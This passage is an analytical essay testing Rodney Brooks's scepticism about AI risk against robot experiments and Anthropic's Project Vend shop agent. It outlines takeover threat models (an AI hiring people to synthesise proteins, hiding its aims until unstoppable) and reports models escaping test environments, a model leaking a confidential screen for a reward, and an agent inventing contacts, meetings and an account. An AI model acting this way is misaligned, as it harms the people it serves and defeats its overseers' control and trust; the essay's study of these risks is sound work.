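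Brooks supported his time scale by comparing AI to flight. People had been flying winged aircraft for over a century before engineers at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do constantly, and the engineers succeeded more by working out the equations of stalled flight than by using faster computers. Brooks thought each of the three conditions was much harder than that, and that meeting them would take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries". Even with spectacular luck, he expected the AI of the next thirty years to have only the intentions of a lizard.

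The analogy makes a long wait plausible, but it doesn't show whether to expect thirty years or three hundred. A few paragraphs later, Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. It found that experts did no better than anyone else, and Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". If so, his own estimate of "centuries" is also a guess.

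A second limitation of the essay is that Brooks set his conditions for a machine that intends to harm people, which he argued would need to understand human goals and motives to be evil. But people could lose control of an AI that has no ill will. A system that does damage while pursuing an ordinary task needs to understand people only well enough to get past those who object.

### Performance and competence

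A few months later, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) explained why he thought intelligent people were overestimating AI. When a person does something well, others reasonably assume that the person can do related things. For example, a stranger who gives clear directions in a foreign city can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. Brooks argued that this inference fails for machines.

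Brooks's first example was chess. Programs on a laptop outplay every human, but they cannot explain why a move is good, except that it leaves the opponent with worse options. They do not know that they are playing a game, or what playing is. His second example was a system that labels a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy". It could not clearly locate the baby in the picture, might give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts, and was useless for telling a robot where to reach to pick the baby up. In 2017 he added a system that correctly labels people playing Frisbee but could not say what shape a Frisbee is or whether a three-month-old can play.

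The distinction is Brooks's most useful contribution to the debate, and it explains a lot of bad forecasting. It is weaker as an argument about danger, because performance alone can cause harm. Brooks's third condition says that an AI needs a deep understanding of humans to outwit them, but his own example is a chess program that outwits grandmasters without understanding them at all. As he observes, it "doesn't know that it is outsmarting the person". Chess has fixed rules and a complete view of the board, so this doesn't settle how well a machine would deceive somebody by email. Settling that requires testing the machine at deception, not just describing what it fails to comprehend.

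The particular gaps have also been closing, and models that accept images now answer the Frisbee questions. Brooks has since applied the distinction to newer systems. In 2024 remarks in Slashdot's *MIT Robotics Pioneer Rodney Brooks On Generative AI*, he said that people judge such a system by "a model of a person's performance on a task" and so become far too optimistic. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks (2025) argued that fluent language leads people into this error just as a human shape does with robots. In *The Myth Buster*, an interview for *Newsweek*, he called language models "bullshitters until we can ground them in reality".

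Brooks's claim that language models do not know what is true has some support. The first time he used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for calling functions in Apple's operating system that did not exist. But his claim has become harder to test as it has become more general. In 2015 he could name what the machine would get wrong, and others could check. The current claim predicts that a language model will make errors, but not which tasks it will fail at or whether those failures would keep it from doing something dangerous.

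### Seven ways to be wrong about AI

The 2017 essay, which *MIT Technology Review* ran in a shorter version, widened the diagnosis to seven errors.

1. People overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The US military nearly cancelled the satellite positioning system GPS several times, and the electrical grid now depends on it.
2. They treat future technology as magic. Isaac Newton, handed an iPhone, would have no way of guessing that it needs recharging.
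3. They infer competence from performance.
4. They use what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, such as "learn" and "understand", which pack many abilities into one term.
5. They assume that exponential growth will continue. The storage of a $400 iPod doubled every year from 2003 to 2007 and then stalled, because it could already hold anyone's music.
6. They imagine Hollywood scenarios, in which one astonishing machine arrives in an otherwise unchanged world.
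7. They forget how slowly people install things. Brooks had seen factories still running Windows 3.0, a system from 1990.

Brooks used these conditions against the best-known thought experiment about loss of control, in which a machine told to make paper clips turns everything in reach into paper clips. His first reply is that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society yet fail to see that it was causing trouble for the people who had set its goal. Melanie Mitchell later made much the same argument, and both are open to the objection that a system may see the trouble and carry on anyway.

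His second reply is better, and it draws on experience that few philosophers have. Factories run on a type of controller that dates from 1968. Engineers connect these controllers point to point, away from any open network, and changing how a production line works can take weeks of consulting, then teams of electricians. Brooks wrote that if an AI tried to convert the world's factories to paper clips, there would be people in the loop "worrying about physical wiring for decades to come". This is a serious obstacle to an AI quickly taking over production, but less of an obstacle to sabotage. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached controllers of this kind in an Iranian uranium plant and drove the centrifuges until many of them failed. Stuxnet took skilled people great effort to build, but they sabotaged the plant from outside without rewiring anything.

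In his discussion of the sixth error, Brooks argues that superintelligent machines will not surprise an unprepared world, because lesser ones will come first. He says merely annoying machines will be followed by grumpy ones, then belligerent ones, and only then by machines that want to be rid of people, and that people will adjust both the machines and the world as they go. If he is right, a sudden takeover is unlikely. But the argument depends on people noticing the early trouble and acting on it, and it gives no reason to worry less about structural risk, which is gradual from the start.

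In a short post on misuse that December, Brooks wrote that he did not think AI "uniquely powerful". He argued that anyone determined to build swarms of killer drones could do so with other technology, so governments that dislike such weapons should ban what the weapons do and not restrict the software. He also challenged those who wanted to control AI research to name one specific change in someone's behaviour that would make the world safer. That was a fair challenge in 2017, when much of the discussion was vague. His first argument overlooks how many more people might be able to cause harm with AI. If a tool lets a hundred times as many people do a harmful thing, it is not very reassuring that an expert could always have done it another way. Whether AI has this effect needs to be tested by experiment.

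### Networks, money and other people's hands

When Brooks published his conditions, two writers had already described how a machine might do without hands. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Sotala and Armstrong's report originated, gave an example in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). It goes like this:

1. An AI with an internet connection learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design new ones.
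2. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make DNA to order and send the products by courier.
3. It finds one person whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the parcels and mixing the contents as instructed.
4. The proteins form a microscopic machine that responds to simple signals, such as sound from a loudspeaker.
5. That machine builds a better one, and before long the AI has manufacturing equipment of its own.

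Bostrom repeated the example in *Superintelligence* (2014) and included it in a more general list of abilities that would let a machine gain power. The machine could steal money and take over other computers by hacking, persuade people to support it or its keepers to let it out, and do profitable work to pay for services and equipment. In his takeover scenario, the machine hides its aims until nobody can stop it.

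Brooks's second condition already covers all this, because he asked for dexterous hands "and/or other tools", and a bank account, a stolen password and a hired courier are tools. Once they count, the condition has little to do with bodies, and a shortage of good robot hands is no reason to think it unmet. The other two conditions also become easier to meet. The person who opens the parcel has a body and a feel for glassware, so the machine needs only enough knowledge of the physical world to write instructions that work. It still needs to handle people, but Yudkowsky's machine only has to find one person on the internet who will do as it asks, which is much easier than outwitting a particular opponent.

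When the economist Russ Roberts interviewed Brooks for Econlib (2018), Roberts summarised Bostrom's idea of a machine that understands people so well that it can fool them into trusting it, and compared it to a medieval view of God. Brooks agreed and said this was why he couldn't argue with Bostrom, since the other side answers any proposed limit by saying the machine will be more powerful than one can imagine. He said, "There are limits on everything we have developed."

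Brooks's remarks on magic count against steps four and five of Yudkowsky's example, and against the idea of a machine that can persuade anybody of anything. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold has since made great progress on predicting the shapes of proteins, but nobody has built anything like the machine in the beaker, and "a superintelligence would find a way" is no evidence that such a machine is possible. The remarks don't count against the second and third steps, because ordinary criminals already order from laboratories, pay strangers and lie about the purpose. A sceptic who wants to rule out machines doing these things has to show that a language-model agent does them badly.

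His point about slow deployment doesn't help his argument much either. Brooks (2026) observes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that software costs nothing to copy if the computers to run it already exist, but that businesses still take twenty years or more to reorganise around it. An intruder does not need to wait for businesses to reorganise, and the computers, payment systems and delivery firms that Yudkowsky's machine relied on were in place in 2008.

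### His record as a forecaster

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. For each event he gave a year by which it would happen, a year before which it would not, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. Very few commentators on AI make predictions that can be checked this way. In January 2026 he judged that his had held up "pretty well", and that where he was wrong he had been a little too optimistic. *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quoted this verdict and presented him as a welcome corrective to the industry.

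Brooks's forecasting record is good on the subjects it covers. He said in 2018 that no robot would be helping old people in and out of bed, washing them and taking them to the toilet before 2028. In July 2026 he counted that forecast as correct ahead of time, since nobody had yet shown a robot that could reliably do even one of these things. But the scoring favours him, because a forecast of "no earlier than 2032" counts as correct if the event happens in 2033, in 2090 or never. Brooks is open about this. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but still expects to mark them as "having been not wrong".

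Brooks's score on AI in general includes a 2018 forecast that the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the method of training neural networks with many layers, between 2023 and 2027. He marks this correct because of language models, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. The date was close, but it is generous to count language models as what comes after deep learning, because they are deep learning on a far larger scale, as his own account of how they work makes clear.

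In the 2017 essay, Brooks argued that self-improving AI was far away because no program could understand a single page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course. Language models now write, explain and correct programs much longer than a page. In January he acknowledged that coding assistants had made "real progress". He called coding a high-impact but narrow field, though it is the one that matters most to anyone worried about AI helping to build better AI.

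Brooks's success in forecasting how slowly robots and driverless taxis would spread is a reason to trust him on how long AI will go without a capable body of its own. It has very little bearing on the "other tools", because none of his 2018 predictions concerns an AI system that breaks into computers, deceives people or hires them.

### Where he stands in 2026

Brooks published three long posts on his blog between January and August 2026, and on several points they differ from what he wrote before.

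| Subject | Earlier view | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Not foreseen in 2018 | The "next big thing", but fit for use only when boxed in |
| Conversational agent with long-term memory | In use by 2025 | "Too optimistic"; existing systems lack a proper memory |
| Programs that understand code | Behind a first-month student (2017) | "Real progress" in coding assistants |
| Robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 (2018) | Unchanged |
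| New technology reshapes the economy | Takes decades | Unchanged; more than fifty years of wide use |
| Malevolent AI | "Most likely, centuries" away (2014) | Neither repeated nor withdrawn |

The most interesting change concerns control. In 2014 Brooks described AI as just a tool. In the January post he predicts that over the next ten years companies will surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". He says most of these mechanisms do not exist yet, and he expects "arms races" over them. He also says nobody can release such models as they come from training. With some amusement, he describes bus advertisements in San Francisco for a firm that offers help when "your AI goes off leash", with the AI drawn as a little devil.

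Brooks has not joined the people he criticised in 2014. He wants to contain language models because they make things up, such as the false precedents they have supplied to lawyers and judges, and he does not suggest that a model might try to escape its limits. But a company that limits what a model can say and do has to solve some of the same problems whether the model is making things up or trying to escape. In the *Newsweek* interview he also insisted that people must always stay in the loop and keep agency over machines, which few of those who fear loss of control would dispute.

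He has not changed his view on speed. In the August post, he separates four time scales that he thinks people confuse. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. About eighty years passed between the first mathematical model of a neuron and today's language models. Hype can appear within a year. Wide deployment takes two decades or more for software and longer for hardware. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Reshaping the economy takes the longest, over fifty years of continuous use.

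A reader suggested in the comments that these cycles were getting shorter. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in every one of his examples. His reply is a sound rule of thumb, but it can't hold in every case, and language models are hard to fit to it because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week within three years of its release. He could fairly answer that using a chatbot is different from reorganising a hospital around it. His argument about time scales is strongest against the gradual version of structural risk, because institutions that take decades to adopt a technology also take decades to become dependent on it.

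In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems (Egan 2026, *Godfather of AI*). Brooks did not mention this in his late-July review, which deals mostly with taxis, robots and rockets, or in the August post, where he cites "AI agents" only as an example of hype, because advertisements for them had spread over San Francisco's buses within a year. He had added nothing further to the blog by early October, though he may have commented on Bluesky, where he also posts.

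Brooks could call the incidents boxing failures by careless engineers, which would fit his January forecast. Or he could attribute them to the annoying machines that he said in 2017 would come before the dangerous ones. His reason for not worrying would then depend on how the companies and governments respond.

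## What a language model knows about the physical world: the household-robot tests

Brooks wants somebody to ground language models in reality. Stevan Harnad described the underlying problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad argued that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

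Harnad's solution was to connect a basic stock of words to the ability to recognise things with the senses, so that the rest of the vocabulary can come from description. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise the first zebra she sees. Harnad's argument therefore allows for much second-hand knowledge, provided that some knowledge is first-hand.

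In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from text has no first-hand experience to draw on. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable, and a very intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it congratulates her and she accepts the reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

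The octopus story separates replies that sound right from replies that work, which is the distinction that matters for risk. But the octopus has overheard only two people, while language models learn from a large share of what people have published, including advice about bears. A current model gives the islander a sensible answer. Bender and Koller could reply that it still does not grasp what she means by "bear", and they may be right, but she would still have the advice she needed. They also limited their argument to text and accepted that a system might learn some meaning from data that pair words with something else. Most leading models now learn from images too.

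Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and has long dismissed fears of AI catastrophe, says that language models lack a model of the physical world, meaning one that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of an object on a table. If you push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun thought that no text explained this and that no language model, however large, would learn it. Models were soon answering questions about the example correctly, although the interview was online by then and may have been in their training data.

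LeCun has a better argument than the table example. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had taken from text. Much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, but text does leave a lot out. He proposes software that learns from video to predict the results of actions, and he left Meta in late 2025 to build it. Such software would not need a body, so his argument applies only to models trained on text, and it would no longer be a reason to worry less about AI risk if his company succeeded.

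### Maps inside a network

If language models only tracked which words follow which, their internal workings should contain nothing like a map. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for one in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They used a probe, a small separate model that tries to read information out of a network's internal state. It works as follows:

1. The researchers feed the network the names of thousands of places. For each name they record the list of numbers, *h*, that one layer of the network produces.
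2. They give the probe the true latitude and longitude, *y*, of most of these places, and choose the weights *W* and *b* in the formula *y* ≈ *Wh* + *b* that make the errors as small as possible.
3. They use the formula to predict the coordinates of the remaining places.

With Meta's Llama 2 models, the predictions put most places in roughly the right part of the world, and a similar probe recovered dates for historical figures and works of art. The formula is a weighted sum, so it can add little geographic information. The network had learned only from text, but its internal numbers must already have contained the locations in a simple form.

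The researchers trained the probe on known locations, so its success shows that location information can be extracted from the network, not that the network uses it. When Gurnee and Tegmark held back whole countries or regions from training, so that the probe had to extrapolate, its predictions got worse but were still better than chance.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a network uses its internal representation of the world. They trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could then read from the network's internal numbers, with few errors, which squares were black, white or empty. When the researchers altered those numbers to encode a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position. This is good evidence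 that the network was using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

An Othello position follows completely from the list of moves, but nobody could reconstruct a particular kitchen from texts about kitchens. A network can also perform well with an inaccurate map. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn routes of New York taxis. Its directions were almost always valid, but they implied a street map with streets that don't exist, and the network did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours. So text can give a network some internal model, and the best way to find out whether that model is good enough to act on is to put a language model in charge of a robot.

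### Butter-Bench

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real workplaces, has come close to building the Roomba with general knowledge that Brooks imagined in 2014. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had six language models control a small wheeled robot and asked them to pass the butter, a task taken from a joke in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. The robot was built on a base from iRobot, the company that makes the Roomba, and had a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms.

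At each step the model received pictures and a map, then chose one action, such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on the map or sending someone a message. Ordinary navigation software handled the movement, so the researchers could test the model's judgement separately from motor skill. Robot makers often divide the work this way, with a language model deciding what to do and another program moving the limbs. Epoch AI notes that Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has used OpenAI's models to make these decisions.

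Three people did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance. Each model attempted each task five times.

| Task | What the robot had to do | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Go to the exit and find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Infer | Say which package probably held the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
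| Absence | Notice that the person had left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Stay until the person confirmed taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Whole delivery | Fetch the butter, deliver it and return to the charger | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall with 40%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 37%, GPT-5 with 30% and Grok 4 with 23%. People averaged 95%. The top two models differ by a single run out of thirty, and all the runs were in one building, so the ranking means little. The gap between models and people is too large for chance to explain. Gemini ER 1.5, a version trained specially for reasoning about robots, scored 27%, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

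This comparison between people and models is the best evidence for the understanding claim in any of the robot tests. The people worked through a screen and saw what the models saw, so a clumsy robot or a poor interface cannot explain the gap. Unlike the models, the people had a lifetime of experience finding their way around buildings and dealing with others in them.

On the planning task, models repeatedly chose points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring the walls in between. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on this task, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because repeated failed attempts sometimes made the robot drift round the corner. On the butter task, Claude identified the right bag as a possibility, turned the robot to get a better view, overshot, turned back too far, reported that it was lost and gave up. GPT-5 found a sticker on the bag about chilling perishables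 and answered correctly.

Some of the worst failures were social. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, and six seconds later it left for the charger. No model in any run detected that the person it was looking for had moved. These failures have little to do with physics, and a system with a body could still make them.

The models' mistakes with stairs are better evidence about the effects of lacking a body. Models sent the robot down stairs until the researchers wrote in the instructions that it had wheels. After that they avoided them, so they already had the general information that wheeled robots can't use stairs and lacked only the fact that this robot had wheels. But they often could not tell stairs from a ramp in the camera image. One model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning to staff. Llama 4 Maverick underestimated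 what the robot could do and sometimes refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although the instructions explained that people would put things on its tray.

### Project Fetch

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead tested whether a model could help people get an unfamiliar machine working. It randomly split eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had one day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own software, and finally with no human steering.

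The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both finished, Claude's team took about half as long. Most of its advantage came in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There were several methods online, some of them wrong, and the team without Claude gave up on the easiest one after reading a false claim about it. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint. Claude's team got its robot to find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but not to bring it back.

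The exact ratio is weak evidence. The test involved only two teams on one day, and the participants used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have struggled more than other people would have.

In a follow-up, *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the robot to a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, with no human help beyond plugging in a laptop, typing the first prompt and approving its commands. The model completed four tasks in under ten minutes, averaged over three trials, compared with 181 and 361 minutes for the two teams. In August 2025 the best Claude model, working alone, had got stuck connecting to the robot. Anthropic made no special effort to improve its models at robotics in between.

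But Opus 4.7 could not fetch the ball either. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but with too little control to bring it home. People using a handheld controller managed this after some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting each push. The tasks Claude now does quickly are ones programmers write about, such as connecting to a camera, reading sensor data and detecting an object in an image. Nudging a light ball across a floor is closer to Dreyfus's tacit skill. Still, one of the researchers, who had more robotics experience, programmed the robot to fetch by itself, so software can do it. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software.

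### Robot arms in 2026

Several teams have since given language models direct control of robot arms, with no learned program in between to turn decisions into movements. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models on bodies ranging from simulated toys to a real robot dog. The models rarely finished whole tasks with a simulated arm, and did better when they wrote or trained the control software instead of steering directly.

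Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, compared language models with 40 specialised robot programs on 42 simulated tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first of all, with an average success rate of 22%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 managed less than 1% with the same controls. Astra's lead hides a very uneven record, as a few of the tasks show:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised program |
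|---|---|---|
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 5% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Sort objects by a verbal description | 30% | 1% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59% |
| Match a mahjong tile | 0% | 90% |

Astra does best on tasks where the hard part is working out what to do, and badly where the hard part is touch, timing or precision. In one attempt at the mahjong task it picked the correct tile, but it never completed the task in fifty tries. While building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one. The comparison with specialised programs slightly favours the language models, because Zhang and colleagues gave only the language models a written description of each task.

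Zhang and colleagues call what is missing physical commonsense, an implicit grasp of contact, force and collision. This is almost exactly what the understanding claim predicts, but they add that their results cannot show whether the cause is missing knowledge, poor vision or an awkward interface. Tests on a real robot had to stop after 33 trials because Astra kept commanding movements that damaged the equipment.

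*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test on real hardware. Nine models controlled a two-armed robot on six tasks, including stacking bowls, capping a pen and storing objects in a safe. Each attempt allowed 40 actions, and partial progress earned partial credit. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest with 48%, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The models usually identified a sensible next step and a way to recover from mistakes, but they seldom finished a whole task because they ran out of actions or did something irreversible. For example, one squeezed the pen cap at a bad angle and shot it out of reach.

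The difference between weaker and stronger models was clearest in the bowl-stacking task. The bowls were too wide to grip across, and every model worked out that it had to pinch the rim. But the rim was so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it had caught the bowl or closed on nothing. The five stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl, and each finished the task in at least 70% of attempts. The weaker ones often misread the sensor and let go of bowls they were already holding. People tend to check a grip by lifting without thinking about it and seldom write it down, but some models without bodies now do it too.

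The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, with an uncertainty range of roughly 36 to 60 days. That rate can't last on this test, since a score of 48% leaves room for only one more doubling. The estimate depends on a few months of data, and GPT-6 Astra graded every attempt from video, including its own. Leet and colleagues give no scores for people using the same commands, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the interface. They also describe a 2026 study by Jia and colleagues in which Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups when it could also write its own control programs, although runs took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

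Many of the models' physical failures have become rarer as the models have improved, which counts against the understanding claim. The remaining failures mostly involve contact, force and timing, as Dreyfus would have expected. The social failures in Butter-Bench are a separate issue, because none of the robot-arm tests included a person who might walk away.

### Grounding without a body

The obvious reply to Harnad is that images, tools and feedback now ground a model's words. Ma and Narayanan (2026) make a philosophical version of this argument in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define intelligence as having four abilities: motivation, prediction, understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They think prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone, but the other three abilities do. An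 agent can't tell good states from bad ones, or learn what its actions cause, unless its symbols are connected to something outside them. That something can be digital, such as a website that changes when the agent acts on it, so they conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

Their example is an agent that has to earn money on the internet. It sells code and data processing, tracks which work pays best, and asks a cooperative person to transfer funds or solve a CAPTCHA. The person only follows the agent's instructions and contributes no ideas.

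The argument is sound as far as it goes, but much of its conclusion comes from its definitions. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in physical space, a far weaker definition than Brooks's, and leave physical skill out of their list of abilities. They concede that physical intuition may need a body, but answer that intelligence does not need physical intuition, because an agent can reach its goals in a digital environment without it. A defender of the understanding claim can accept all of this, because that claim is about grasping the physical world, and an agent may be very intelligent online and still make physical mistakes when directing a robot. Ma and Narayanan also expect that artificial intelligence will probably come first from systems with bodies, because a rich enough digital world is hard to build.

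In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that moving through space teaches nothing special. A robot learns cause and effect by choosing actions and seeing the results, but a program that acted on language or data could do the same, and enough recorded observations might work as well. They argue that living things differ because they have to keep themselves in existence and can change what they sense and do to manage it. A phone isn't harmed by running out of power, since it works again once somebody charges it. By this standard, an ordinary robot is hardly more embodied than a chatbot.

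An episode from the Butter-Bench robot tests is a strong reply to the view that putting a language model into a robot would supply what it lacks. The robot's battery could run flat, and when the charger failed during early testing, Claude Sonnet 3.5 filled pages with mock error messages and the lyrics of a musical about docking. Later models did not do this. Nothing in the episode suggests that the robot's body gave the model a stake in staying charged.

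The 2026 results support the view that grounding is a matter of degree and can come from several sources. Feedback gave the stronger models a good enough understanding of a secure grip to stack the bowls. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Astra an example of each task to copy, but its overall success didn't improve, so seeing a task done is not enough by itself. Nobody has yet found a way to give a model a feel for contact by describing it.

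### What a harmful plan would have to know

Harmful plans differ greatly in how much physical understanding they need. Breaking into a computer or emptying an account takes almost none. Instructing a person takes more, though the person can report back and send photographs when something goes wrong. Project Fetch is a fair model of a language model instructing people. Claude helped people who knew little about robots to run one, at a time when it could not run the robot alone, and it was most useful where they needed technical knowledge that had been written down.

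Yudkowsky's machine in the beaker is at the other extreme, and would have to work in conditions that nobody has ever described. A planner would need either a very accurate model of the physical world or many rounds of experiment. The evidence from robots gives little reason to think language models have the first, and experiments take time and leave traces.

Long plans are also fragile. A plan with ten physical steps that each work nine times in ten succeeds about one time in three if no step can be retried. Mistakes that can't be undone, like the pen cap, make this worse. But this is less reassuring if the planner can make many attempts. A household robot has to succeed nearly every day to be worth having, while an attacker may need to succeed only once, so a 40% score doesn't show that a system could not do serious harm.

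A model can leak information from an office without understanding the place well, and poor understanding can itself cause harm. Sharrock and colleagues told models that the robot's charger was broken and offered to fix it in return for information from a co-worker's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of a confidential screen, perhaps because it couldn't make out what was on it. GPT-5 refused to share the picture but revealed the laptop's location.

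To carry out a plan against opposition, an AI must also keep track of where people are, what they have noticed and when they will act. The 2025 models failed at the simplest version of this when they did not notice that a desk was empty.

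## Project Vend: a language model runs a shop

A small shop is a good test of the action claim. The shopkeeper has to choose stock, set prices and deal with customers for weeks. An agent can do all this from a computer and pay someone to carry the boxes. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the Butter-Bench robot tests, had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stacked baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs had first tried the idea in a simulation called Vending-Bench. Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* covers the first attempt with real customers.

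### What the agent controlled

The agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the experimenters nicknamed Claudius. They told it that it owned a vending machine, gave it an opening balance, and instructed it to make a profit, warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout, and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

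Claudius relied on people for all physical tasks. Andon Labs staff restocked and inspected the machine for an hourly fee and answered questions for free. Andon Labs also received the agent's emails to wholesalers and posed as the wholesaler without telling it. Claudius made the business decisions, but it never dealt directly with an outside supplier.

### The first month

Claudius did some of the job well. When somebody asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It started taking pre-orders for special items after a customer suggested it, and it refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

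It lost money, though, and the steepest fall in the shop's net value came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Only once did it raise a price because of high demand, from $2.50 to $2.95 for some citrus fruit. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

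Customers also talked Claudius into discounts, and it gave some things away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered 25% off to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Project Vend gives the goal claim only mixed support. The agent kept the shop going for a month without anyone prompting each step, but it regularly put the latest customer's wishes ahead of its instruction to make a profit. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. If so, the failure came from its training, not from its lack of a body.

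On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It recovered after noticing that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting, which never took place, where security staff told it that somebody had altered it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person.

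Sceptics could cite this episode as a strong example of words without grounding. Nearly all the text a model learns from comes from people with bodies, so a model that loses track of its role may well continue writing as one of them. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. Claudius's instructions plainly stated that it was a digital agent, but after weeks of operation its writing no longer reflected this. Claudius never delivered anything, so the failure was fairly harmless, though it would worry a customer expecting a delivery.

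### Seven machines

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The machines had run on six models and together sold a little over $14,000 of goods. Andon Labs was blunter than Anthropic had been, reporting in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which it sold everything for a dollar, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also offered $50 of shop credit for $1. A customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. When someone asked whether the sale was viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for help and cancelled the orders.

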